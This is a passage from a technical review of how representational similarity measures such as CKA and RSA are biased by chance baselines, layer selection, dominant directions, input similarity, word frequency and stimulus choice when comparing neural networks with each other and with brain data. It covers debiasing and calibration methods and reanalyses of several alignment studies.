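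That reply works for claims about structure but not for the inference from similar structure to shared concepts, because whether a person has the concept of a dog does not depend on which similarity measure is used. Anyone who makes that inference has to explain why their measure captures what having the concept requires. If it requires only telling animals from tools, a measure dominated by the strongest direction, such as CKA, is suitable. If it requires extending what one learns about dogs to the right other animals, as in the parasite example, the nearest neighbours matter most, and a CKA of 0.97 does not compensate for a neighbour score of 0.

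Claims that one network is more human-like than another depend more on the choice of measure, since about a quarter of such comparisons could reverse under another common measure. They are also easier to bias, because a researcher who tries several measures can report the one with the clearest trend. Huh and colleagues switched from CKA to a nearest-neighbour measure, but they disclosed the change and gave a reason for it. Without such a reason, a ranking should at least hold under a different measure, and preferably with different items too, since changing the items can matter more.

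## What the score would be if nothing, or everything, were shared

Systems A and B have a linear CKA of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. When B's rows are shuffled, so that A's dog may line up with B's axe, the score still averages 0.27 across the 720 possible orders. In 64 of those orders, it is at least as high as for the true pairing. The baseline for these two systems is therefore well above 0, and six items are too few to rule out chance. The top of the scale needs a similar check, because noise in human data keeps even a perfect model below 1.

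### Why unrelated systems score above zero

Researchers can compute the numerator of linear CKA from columns instead of items. They take the covariance between each column of one table and each column of the other, square these covariances and add them up. Unrelated columns still covary slightly by luck, some positively and some negatively, and squaring makes all of these accidents count as similarity. For two unrelated tables of n items, with d_x and d_y independent columns of unit variance, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that the expected total is

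d_x d_y / (n − 1)

The total grows as either table gains columns and shrinks as researchers add items. CKA's normalisation doesn't remove this effect, so its baseline rises with the ratio of columns to items.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for CKA that reduces to d / (d + n + 1) for two tables of random numbers with n rows and d columns each. In THINGS-data, the fMRI participants saw 720 objects (the rows), and the visual area V1 has about 1,000 voxels per person (the columns). If those voxels and a network layer of 1,000 units contained only random noise, the CKA between them would be about 0.58.

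This happens because random patterns with many columns are all roughly the same distance apart. Two systems that place every item equally far from every other have the same geometry, even if neither carries any information about the items.

Real columns overlap in what they carry, which lowers the baseline. For linear CKA, the average over all possible shuffles is exactly

√(D_x D_y) / (n − 1)

where D_x and D_y are the effective dimensionalities of the two systems. A and B each have an effective dimensionality of 1.36, and 1.36 / 5 gives the 0.27 above. A network that spreads its variance over more directions therefore gets a higher CKA with anything, including shuffled data.

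Other measures are less affected. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width. RSA with a Pearson or Spearman correlation averages exactly zero over all shuffles because a correlation subtracts the mean distance, though any single shuffle can give a score above or below zero.

Murphy and colleagues compared two vision networks with the fMRI and MEG recordings in THINGS-data, using the true pairing of pictures and responses, a shuffled pairing, and random numbers in place of the brain data. Ordinary CKA was high even for the random numbers. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher with the true pairing than with the shuffled one, and for MEG the two were equal. A researcher who saw only the scores for the true pairing could have reported that both networks resembled the MEG responses.

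Debiased CKA corrects this by leaving out each item's inner product with itself and adjusting the centring to match. These inner products are always positive, and in wide tables they dominate the ordinary score. Debiased CKA can be negative, and it was close to zero for both the random and the shuffled data. With the true pairing, it was small but positive for fMRI and showed the familiar pattern of early visual areas matching early layers best. There was no match for MEG, though Murphy and colleagues think less noisy data might reveal one. Kornblith and colleagues had already recommended this correction in an updated version of their 2019 paper, but later studies of networks and brains often don't specify which version of CKA they used.

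### Picking the best pair of layers

Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks should match, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Huh and colleagues did this in their test of images and captions. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs. If unrelated pairs had independent scores that followed a bell curve, the best of 768 would typically be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effective number of comparisons, but a deeper network still has more chances of getting a high score by chance.

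*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives an upper bound on the effect. If μ is the average score for unrelated layers, σ describes how widely the scores scatter, M is the number of pairs and C is a constant, then

expected best score ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

The researchers also simulated pairs of networks whose layers held only random numbers. The best CKA was clearly higher with 128 layers per network than with two.

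Larger networks tend to be wider and deeper, so both effects raise their scores. This is a serious problem for the claim that networks converge as they grow, because these effects alone would produce the trend the claim predicts.

### Recalibrating the score

Shuffling can correct for both effects at once, provided that the researcher repeats the whole analysis on the shuffled data. The method in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shuffles the items of one network, using the same new order for all its layers, then recomputes every layer pair and keeps the best score. After a few hundred repetitions, the researcher takes the score that only 5% of the results exceed as a threshold. The calibrated score is

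(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.25. For A and B, the threshold is above 0.97, so their calibrated CKA is 0.

If researchers calibrate each pair of layers separately and then pick the best score, the picking still inflates the result. In simulations, the full procedure, which also corrects for the picking, gave false alarms no more than 5% of the time. It also detected a planted similarity more often as the researchers made it stronger, so the correction doesn't simply suppress every score.

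The team then repeated the test of the Platonic representation hypothesis on the same 1,024 images and captions, using 204 pairs, each with one vision network and one language model. For each measure, they correlated the scores with the language models' capability ranking.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw scores | Correlation with capability, calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
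| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to near neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Much of the trend in CKA therefore came from width and depth. The researchers report no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size, although a correlation of 0.45 suggests a weaker trend. The trend in neighbour scores remained after calibration. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the networks seemed to match in which items are neighbours but not in how far apart they are. The same contrast between CKA and neighbour scores appeared with videos and text, but only for the larger video networks.

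On this evidence, the team proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two systems with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not hold. Even "local" overstates the agreement, since the match between images and text fell quickly when Koepke and colleagues searched larger galleries.

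### Links or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that the comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and records only which items are neighbours, while CKA is global and also depends on numerical similarities. The CKA trend might therefore have disappeared because CKA uses those numbers rather than because it is global.

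To separate the two with a global measure that ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all the items with the least total length. They then counted the share of links that appear in both systems' trees. In A, the tree links the dog to the wolf and the wolf to the cat. In B, it links the dog to the cat and the cat to the wolf. The tools follow the same pattern, and one more link joins the two groups. If both systems use the same link there (several are tied), they share three of their five links, compared with a chance level of one third.

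With the same calibration, tree overlap was above chance for each of the same 204 pairs, and it rose with capability much as the neighbour score did. The two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence on which items are linked extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

However, the tree is less global than this suggests. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Some of the close agreement between the two measures therefore follows from how the tree is constructed. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

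Their other experiment gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two systems:

weight = exp(−|log(length in first / length in second)| / τ)

They first put the lengths in each system on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link whose length differs by 10% keeps 91% of its weight when τ is 1, 39% when τ is 0.1, and almost none when τ is 0.01.

| τ | Neighbour score, as share of unweighted score | Tree overlap, as share of unweighted score |
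|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test has to lower the scores, so the fall itself proves little. The advantage of more capable models also shrank on both measures, which is stronger evidence. Even so, the distances are not wildly different, since mismatches of roughly 10 to 20% would be enough to produce the first two rows. The experiment supports convergence on which items belong together much better than convergence on exact distances, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the contrast between local and global measures.

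### What shuffling cannot rule out

A score that beats the shuffled baseline shows that the two systems' responses to the same items are related, but not what relates them. In the earlier example of animals on grass and tools on a bench, shuffling the photographs breaks the match between backgrounds along with everything else, so two systems that respond only to the background would easily beat the baseline. Adding more photographs of the same kind would make the result more statistically significant, but it still wouldn't show whether the systems share concepts.

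To test whether A and B also agree within the groups, a researcher can shuffle B's animals only among themselves, and its tools likewise. Every such shuffle preserves the contrast between animals and tools, so the true pairing should outscore most of them only if A and B agree within the groups. For A and B, 32 of the 36 possible orders give a CKA at least as high as the true pairing does. Their score of 0.97 is therefore not evidence of agreement beyond the broad contrast.

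Restricted shuffles are also needed when the items are not independent. If a stimulus set has twelve photographs of each object, an unrestricted shuffle mixes them with photographs of other objects and destroys similarities that any system sensitive to appearance would share. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends shuffles that preserve such groups.

When a confound is suspected, a useful baseline is the score of a system that has only the confound. One example is the vision network that scored 0.33 on the layout of vowels without ever processing speech. A speech model has to beat that score, as well as the shuffled one, before its match is much evidence about speech.

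### How high a perfect model could score

In RSA, a model's score is usually the average of its correlations with each person's distances. The noise ceiling is therefore the average score that the true model of what people share would get. It is below 1 because each person's distances also contain measurement noise and individual quirks.

Researchers usually estimate the noise ceiling as a range. For the upper bound, they take the set of distances that fits everyone best, often the group average, and correlate it with each person's distances. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* points out that this overestimates the ceiling, because the average includes each person's noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's distances with the average of everyone else's. This underestimates the ceiling, because an average of noisy data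 from a few people only approximates the true model.

If four people's distances each consist of the same true pattern plus independent noise, the expected correlations depend on how strong the noise is.

| Comparison | Noise variance equal to that of the true pattern | Noise variance four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One person with the average of the other three (lower bound) | 0.61 | 0.29 |
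| True pattern with one person | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| One person with the average of all four (upper bound) | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| A flawed model, correlated at 0.7 with the true pattern | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The same flawed model scores below the noise ceiling with the better data but within the ceiling's range with the noisier data. This happens because noise reduces the ceiling's lower bound more than it reduces the model's score.

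*Statistical inference on representational geometries* therefore treats a model near the ceiling as impossible to reject with the available data, and calls for more data to reveal its remaining faults. This weakens Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's conclusion that their combined model fully explained human IT, because their noise ceiling, 0.26 to 0.48, is wide enough to include many different models.

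### People as the standard

Some noise ceilings come from repeated measurements of one person, so they allow for noise but not for differences between people. Agreement between people is the more natural standard for inferring shared concepts. Two people's brains respond somewhat differently to a picture of a dog, but nobody takes this as proof that they have different concepts of dogs. It would be unreasonable to require a network to match a person more closely than other people do.

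*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* turns this idea into a statistical test. Researchers choose a measure, then calculate the distance between every pair of brains and between the model and each brain. The model passes if the two sets of distances do not differ significantly and the model-to-brain distances are not systematically larger. A full model of a person would also have to pass a similar test of behaviour.

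The paper reports that some models reach about 90% of the agreement between individuals on common recordings from macaque IT and on human fMRI responses to natural images. Models remain well below that level for hearing, language and understanding of physical events. For hearing, the evidence includes *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, which compared each person's distances between sounds with the average for the other participants.

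The test is easy to pass when there are few participants. With three, as in the fMRI part of THINGS-data, a symmetric measure such as RSA gives three distances between people and three between the model and people. A two-sided rank test on three values against three cannot reach the usual 5% level, so no model could fail that part. The proposal's defenders accept that poor data make the test too lenient. They recommend checking whether agreement between individuals keeps rising as researchers record more neurons or show more items, which would mean the standard is still too low.

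A model can score above the human level without being more humanlike than a person, because a comparison between two people has noise on both sides. In the table above, the true pattern correlates with a person at 0.71, while two people correlate at 0.50. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* recommends correcting both figures for noise, and adds that a model trained on varied data may resemble an average brain more than any individual's. A score below the human level doesn't prove that a model learns differently, either. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found that identical networks trained on separate samples of the same task resembled each other less when the training data were noisier.

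Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, applied the human standard to 47 vision models across 19 visual areas. They used fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos, from the dataset described in *Modeling short visual events through the BOLD moments video fMRI dataset*. With linear predictivity, the best models in most areas matched the agreement between two people or exceeded it by up to 33%. With RSA, no model got above 86% of that level in any area. In V1, the best model reached 110% of the human level with linear predictivity and 57% with RSA.

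The result for linear predictivity is less impressive than it sounds. The model at 110% in V1 explained only 17% of the variance in people's responses, so one person's recording explained even less of another's. A network also has an advantage over a person as a predictor because its activity has no measurement noise. It has the same advantage in RSA and still scores lower than a person does, so the RSA result is better evidence of a real difference. Averaging the responses of the other nine people removes much of the noise and sets a substantially higher target, which Höfling and colleagues suggest may be more meaningful than one based on any single person.

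They then compared brains and models on their whole profile of scores across all 19 areas, rather than on one score per area. One person's V1, for example, resembles another person's V1 most, nearby areas somewhat less, and distant areas less still. Human profiles were stable from person to person. For V1, individual profiles correlated at 0.91 on average with a reference made from other people. People's profiles resembled each other more than any model's profile resembled the human one, and some of the models with the highest scores in an area had profiles unlike that area's. A model that predicts V1 and much later areas equally well may provide useful features for prediction, but it is a poor model of V1 in particular.

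This is good evidence that current vision models are not organised like the human visual system, at least for short videos. It is less direct evidence against shared concepts, because people's visual systems also have similar wiring. A network could fail to reproduce the relations between V1 and later areas and still group dogs, wolves and cats as people do.

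## When a few strong directions or word frequency produce the score

Deleting the axis that separates animals from tools lowers the linear CKA between systems A and B from 0.97 to 0.02, and RSA with a Pearson correlation from 0.83 to −0.04. The deletion doesn't change how either system arranges the animals among themselves or the tools among themselves, so one broad contrast accounted for nearly all of the agreement.

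Because CKA multiplies the two systems' variances, the size of this effect depends on the variance spectrum, the list of a system's variances along its principal directions from largest to smallest. Suppose that two networks each have half of their variance along one direction and spread the rest evenly over 50 others. If they agree perfectly on the first direction and not at all on the other 50, their CKA is

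0.5² / (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²) = 0.98

Half of the variance in each network has no counterpart in the other, yet this lowers their CKA score by only 0.02. RSA also tends to be dominated by a few strong directions. In real networks, the variance can be concentrated enough for this to matter, as in the ImageNet comparison of images and captions, where three directions dominated CKA.

### Outliers and displaced groups

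A strong direction need not come from a broad category. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copied a network's table, moved some of the items in the copy a long way in one direction, and compared the copy with the original. They proved that as the distance grows, linear CKA approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖m‖² / average squared length) × √D

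where ρ is the share of the items that belong to one of the two groups (moved or unmoved), m is that group's average position in the original, and D is the effective dimensionality. All lengths are measured from the centre of the table. If a researcher moves only the dog in a copy of system A, the limit is 0.2 × (29 / 29.7) × 1.17 = 0.23, although the other five items keep exactly the same arrangement. With thousands of items, moving just one of them far enough brings CKA close to zero.

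They also tried this on a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, using its representations of 10,000 images just before the output. They moved all the representations of one class without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly fell to about zero, while one linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA drastically, but it had to be moved much farther.

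In another experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained the network to keep its outputs the same while moving the CKA scores between its layers toward a chosen target.

| Target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |

Researchers could make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin with little loss of accuracy. In the network whose layers had all become similar, they found that training had moved a set of images from one class far from the rest, although they had not specified that method.

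Ordinary training has no such target, and Davari and colleagues accept that these transformations may never arise in many applications. The experiments show that CKA can change greatly while a network's behaviour hardly changes, but they don't show how often this happens. It does happen without deliberate manipulation. The team cites Nguyen and co-authors, who traced high CKA scores between the later layers of very large networks to a few dominant images.

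In that case the outliers raised the score. An outlier lowers CKA when only one system has it and raises CKA when both do. Without their first axis, A and B have a CKA of 0.02. If both also place the dog 10 units from everything else on a new axis, their CKA rises to 0.91. In a comparison with people, one odd photograph that a network and a brain both treat as exceptional could have the same effect, so it is worth recomputing the score without suspected outliers.

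### Irrelevant activity that hides a shared signal

Strong directions can also make two systems that carry the same signal look different. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) penalised similarity to a reference network during training to get networks that solved a task differently. They recognised that a network could avoid most such penalties by keeping the reference solution in a few directions and filling the others with irrelevant activity.

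In the worked example, suppose a copy of system A has a third axis with the values 10, 5, −15, −10, −5 and 15, which are unrelated to the first two axes. CKA between A and the copy falls from 1 to 0.21, although the copy still contains everything in A. Regression predicts A perfectly from the copy, but explains only 20% of the variance in the copy from A. Qian and Pehlevan derive the same pattern for large networks. With enough noise, CKA and linear predictivity from the reference network both approach zero, while predictivity in the other direction stays at 1.

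They say that RSA also approaches zero. That is true of RSA with a Pearson correlation, but they analyse the cosine similarity between squared distances, without subtracting the mean. Their formula for it equals the average squared distance divided by the root mean square of the squared distances, and this ratio doesn't shrink as the number of items grows.

A low score between a network and a brain is weak evidence that they share nothing. If a brain area encodes the same distinctions as the network but much of its activity reflects something else, CKA can be low even though a regression accurately predicts the network's activations from the brain activity.

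### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two photographs with similar colours and outlines are similar before any network processes them. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of three networks: one trained normally, one trained to memorise random labels, and one with random weights. Cui, Kumar and colleagues attributed such scores to the inputs in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022). Early layers tend to keep similar images close together whatever their weights are, so even unrelated networks end up with similar geometries.

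They demonstrated this with the first layer of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, and 20 CIFAR-10 photographs. Two copies of the network scrambled with different random noise had a CKA of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and a version of it trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, though the second pair ought to have much more in common. Shuffling the photographs would not reveal this problem, just as it would not reveal a shared response to the background.

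Their correction subtracts the part of each similarity matrix that the inputs predict:

K′ = K − αK₀

Here K is the network's matrix of inner products, K₀ is the same matrix computed from the raw images, and α is the multiple of K₀ that fits K best. They then adjust the corrected matrices to remove negative eigenvalues and compute CKA from the result. The score fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the expected order. A score of 0.43 is still high for two random networks, perhaps partly because ordinary CKA is inflated with only 20 items.

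In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of trained networks with 50 pairs of random ones. Correcting CKA raised the share of trained pairs that scored clearly above the random ones from 24% to 50%, averaged over the network's eight blocks of layers. Correcting RSA raised it from 2% to 25%. Neither measure separated the two groups in the deeper blocks, with or without the correction.

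The same correction is possible when one of the systems is human, but it can remove too much. Dogs and wolves look alike partly because they are closely related, so subtracting similarity of appearance also subtracts some of the evidence that a network and a person both group them as a kind. The corrected score tests for agreement beyond appearance and underestimates agreement on any concept that is correlated with appearance.

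### Word frequency

How often a word occurred in the training text can affect a model's geometry. BERT gives a word a different list of numbers in every sentence, so each word corresponds to a cloud of points. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) measured each cloud by the radius of the smallest sphere that contains the points for ten occurrences of the word. Across 500 words, the radius correlated at 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency.

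Common words also tend to have more meanings, which could widen their clouds. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius, the number of meanings alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%. Frequency therefore explains some variation that the number of meanings does not.

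Researchers usually compare words by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two lists of numbers. A wide cloud covers a wide range of angles, so a randomly chosen occurrence of a common word is more likely to point away from a related word. The 2021 study converted cosine similarities to the 0-to-10 scale on which people had rated pairs of words. The converted score for "alcohol" and "chemistry", which have small clouds, was 5.8, higher than the human rating of 3.6. For "eliminate" and "out", which have large clouds, it was 0.76, well below the human rating of 4.4.

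The 2022 study found the same bias in a task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, human judges marked 54% as having the same meaning, while a cutoff on cosine similarity classified 25% that way. In a second dataset, cosine similarity was lower for common words even among pairs that people had rated equally similar.

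Adding word frequency to cosine similarity barely improved predictions of the human ratings, raising the explained variation from 44.3% to 44.6%. So frequency clearly affects BERT's geometry but has little effect on people's judgments of meaning, and this difference lowers the match between the two.

Word frequency can raise the similarity score when the human data also depend on frequency. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) lists word frequency among the properties that let a model predict brain responses without sharing the brain's way of processing language. The score could also rise if the stimulus words were chosen unevenly. If every animal name were common and every tool name rare, a model that arranged words only by frequency would separate animals from tools, as people do.

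The distortion may be partly correctable. Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity in language models, and that giving every dimension the same variance brings cosine similarity closer to human judgments. Zhou and colleagues suggest trying their methods. *Back to the Feature* examines which dimensions of a model's embeddings contribute to its match with brain recordings from people listening to a story. Both frequency studies used BERT, so they don't show how large the effect is in current models.

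### Sentence length and position in brain scores

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues published an influential comparison of 43 language models with human brain recordings. The best model, OpenAI's GPT2-XL, accounted for all of the variance in one dataset that could be explained given the noise. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted the recordings better, and even untrained models did surprisingly well. The team took GPT2-XL's score and the link with next-word prediction as evidence that the brain also works by predicting what comes next.

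Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same data and found a flaw in how the original study tested its predictions. The study assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from the same passage could appear in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar responses whatever they mean. The reanalysis tested a baseline with no linguistic content, which treated sentences as similar only if they were close together in the same passage. With random assignment, this baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did.

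*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), a fuller reanalysis by the same group, held out whole passages instead. The baseline's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell, but it stayed significantly above the baseline's in all three datasets. Among models that process words in context, the link between how well they predict words and how well they predict brain activity was no longer significant.

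The group then measured how much of GPT2-XL's remaining score simpler properties could account for:

share accounted for = 1 − [R²(simple + GPT2-XL) − R²(simple)] / R²(GPT2-XL)

The numerator is what GPT2-XL adds to a regression that already includes the simple properties. Feghhi and colleagues applied this ratio to two experiments in which people read short passages one sentence at a time.

| Properties included | Share of GPT2-XL's score, first experiment | Second experiment |
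|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also one fixed embedding per word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also embeddings for separate senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

For untrained GPT2-XL, length and position alone accounted for 98.4% and 100%. An untrained model carries this information because its design gives each position in the text its own vector. Its units also have a positive average output, so summing their activity over a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The success of untrained models on these data is therefore not evidence that their design is brain-like.

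The 81% and 90% for the trained model are weaker evidence against shared concepts than they appear. Fixed word embeddings place "dog" near "wolf", so they carry a good deal of word meaning. If the embeddings account for much of the score, the match may rest on the meanings of individual words rather than on how the model combines them. That would weaken the claim that GPT2-XL processes sentences as people do, but it is compatible with shared concepts. The 39% and 61% for length and position are a bigger problem for shared concepts, because sentence length has nothing to do with what a sentence means.

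Even those don't show that the brain was responding to length or position. The calculation assigns to the simple properties any brain activity that both they and GPT2-XL could explain. In one of the datasets, brain activity rises from word to word as a sentence's meaning builds up, so position is correlated with meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say that the two cannot be separated in these data. They also warn that noise affects regressions with many columns more, which puts GPT2-XL at a disadvantage against a handful of simple properties.

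In *Open reviews*, Nastase (2025) reviewed a draft of the 2026 paper and called its criticism of the earlier methods "unequivocally correct", but warned against extending it to the whole field. The paper's three datasets come from ten, five and five people, and their materials are mostly short or artificial. In studies of about 100 people, models that were better at predicting words also predicted brain activity better. Many groups had already held out continuous stretches of text for testing and controlled for properties such as word rate. The published paper limits its conclusions to the three datasets and reports that only one of 28 studies using other data had assigned test items at random.

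Other experiments also suggest that simple properties don't fully explain the scores. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the correlation with brain activity remains after the number of dimensions is reduced, and that it appears only for models trained on human language. A model trained on another kind of sequence could still register length and position, so those two properties are unlikely to explain the difference. In the podcast study by Cheng and colleagues, random codes for words predicted brain activity far less well than language models did.

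*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* trained models to predict brain activity poorly while still predicting text well. These models did worse on a large set of language tests, so the training had removed something useful for language. That may not have been meaning, because a model that represented word order poorly would also do worse.

Jia tested language models on three further datasets with strict controls, such as shifting the model's activity in time, and none of the results passed. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity even before the controls. Because the models mostly failed to predict brain activity, these results add little to the case that simple properties explain successful predictions.

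### Why simple features take up more variance

One defence of measures such as CKA is that variance indicates importance, so strong directions should count for more. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested how closely variance reflects a feature's role in a network. They trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even. Each feature had its own output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new lists.

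The easy feature still accounted for far more of the variance than the hard feature in the layer before the output. Along the two strongest principal directions, the lists formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Someone who looked only at those directions would conclude that the network did not represent the hard feature, even though its outputs for that feature were all correct.

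This is partly because networks learn easy features first. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Networks can also compute hard features in more ways, using different intermediate steps. When the researchers counted the variance from every combination of the four relevant entries and also taught the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. They found similar biases in other network designs and on language and vision tasks, although some combinations of design and training method weakened or reversed them.

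Two networks that share only the easy feature can look very similar, because that feature dominates both geometries. Networks can also look different even though both compute the hard feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) explains that each network may spread a complex feature over many directions in its own way, which makes its activity less similar to that of another network trained on the same task.

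The bias matters for concepts because the distinctions between them are often complicated. Recognising fur is presumably easier than working out that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it has come to look like a cat. A network could do both while its geometry mostly reflects fur. Its CKA with human data could then be high because people also group furry animals together, and the score would change little if the network could no longer tell that the animal was still a skunk.

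### What removing a covariate can repair

A researcher who can measure the simple property can remove its influence from both systems and compare what remains. The correction for input similarity does this for CKA. For RSA, researchers usually use a partial correlation. They make a third list of distances based only on that property, use it to predict each system's distances, subtract the predictions, and correlate the remainders.

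The result depends on how the researcher removes the property. If the third list for A and B contains 0 for two items of the same kind and 1 for an animal and a tool, the partial correlation is −0.77, whereas deleting the axis gave −0.04. Without the axis, the nine distances between animals and tools range from 0 to 5, and the two systems agree exactly on five of them. In the partial correlation, those nine distances still include the wide gap between the groups, so they range only from 10 to 11.2. The six distances within groups then largely determine the result, and the systems mostly disagree on those. Both calculations show that the original 0.83 came from the broad contrast, but the remaining correlation is close to zero when the axis is deleted and strongly negative in the partial correlation.

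Removing a covariate's influence also requires modeling the right form of relationship. Cui and colleagues assume that input similarity makes a linear, additive contribution to a network's similarities, and they found that nonlinear terms did not improve the fit. For word frequency, a linear correction raised the figure only from 44.3% to 44.6%, which led Zhou and colleagues to conclude that such a correction cannot solve the problem. If researchers measure a property poorly, the correction will leave some of its influence in place, and it won't remove the influence of properties they didn't consider.

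No calculation can separate two properties that always occur together in the stimulus set. If every long sentence is also complicated, removing length removes complexity too. A score of zero could then mean either that the systems share only length or that the correction removed what they shared about meaning. Removing a covariate also doesn't make a weak feature stronger. Once the largest direction is gone, the next largest dominates the score, and a complex feature may still contribute very little. Testing that feature requires items that differ on it but match on simpler properties.

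## How the choice of items changes the score

Adding an item can change a similarity score even if neither system changes. RSA with a Pearson correlation gives systems A and B a score of −0.85 on the three animals alone. Adding the hammer raises the score to 0.80 because both systems place it far from every animal.

A match between a neural network and humans on one set of items may not hold for other items. The mix of categories can determine the score, and so can features that vary together or the range of difficulty.

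### The mix of categories

In most comparisons nobody knows what the score should be, so it is hard to tell whether changing the items made the result worse or just different. Khaous and Wisniewski avoided this problem by using vowels. Every vowel has a position in a two-dimensional acoustic layout, set by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which can be measured from a recording. Khaous and Wisniewski compared this layout with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. The sources of these representations included trained speech and audio models, untrained networks and simple descriptions of the sound spectrum that involve no learning.

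The study measured how far the trained models beat the simple spectral descriptions and found a gap of 0.0545. The researchers then recalculated the gap for 500 random sets of English vowels at each of six set sizes. For two random sets of five vowels, the gaps differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the 0.0545 gap. Allowing only sets as spread out as the vowels of real languages reduced that difference by about a fifth.

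The number of vowels hardly affected the average gap, which differed by 0.005 between sets of five and the full 28. It did affect how much the results varied between sets of the same size. The table gives the correlation between the model rankings from two random sets.

| Vowels in each set | All 27 representations | The 16 trained or spectral ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
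| 20 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Five vowels give only ten distances, so a single unusual vowel can change the ranking. Switching from RSA to Procrustes distance on the same English vowels gave a correlation of 0.64 among the 16. The choice of vowels therefore affects the ranking less than the choice of measure does when the set is reasonably large, but more when the set is very small.

Researchers also decide how finely to divide the items. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into 12 groups, every score rose, but the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. Coarse groups make weak models look better than they are. Routine filtering can also change the results. In Polish, the simple spectral descriptions scored 0.047 higher than the trained models, but discarding vowels shorter than a tenth of a second reduced the difference to 0.002.

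The layout in this experiment is acoustic, not human, so the results don't show how much the choice of items would change a network's match with people. They do show that the choice of items can change scores a lot even without noisy human data, since the acoustic layout was almost perfectly reproducible. The difference between the two kinds of representation was also small, with both typically scoring above 0.85. A different choice of items would be less likely to overturn a larger difference between models.

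*Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) used RSA to compare 14 vision networks with human fMRI responses. Some networks fully captured how early visual areas represent real-world objects, but none fully captured how early or late areas represent artificial objects, although the same brain circuits process both. A study limited to photographs of real-world objects would have missed this difference.

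Rankings of models may be no more stable. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) ranked networks trained with different learning rules and checked whether the order held across stimulus sets. The Kendall correlation between the orders was 0.40 in V1 and −0.40 in IT, and it was not significant in any area. With so few learning rules to rank, the test could easily have missed a fairly stable order, but the results give no reason to assume there is one.

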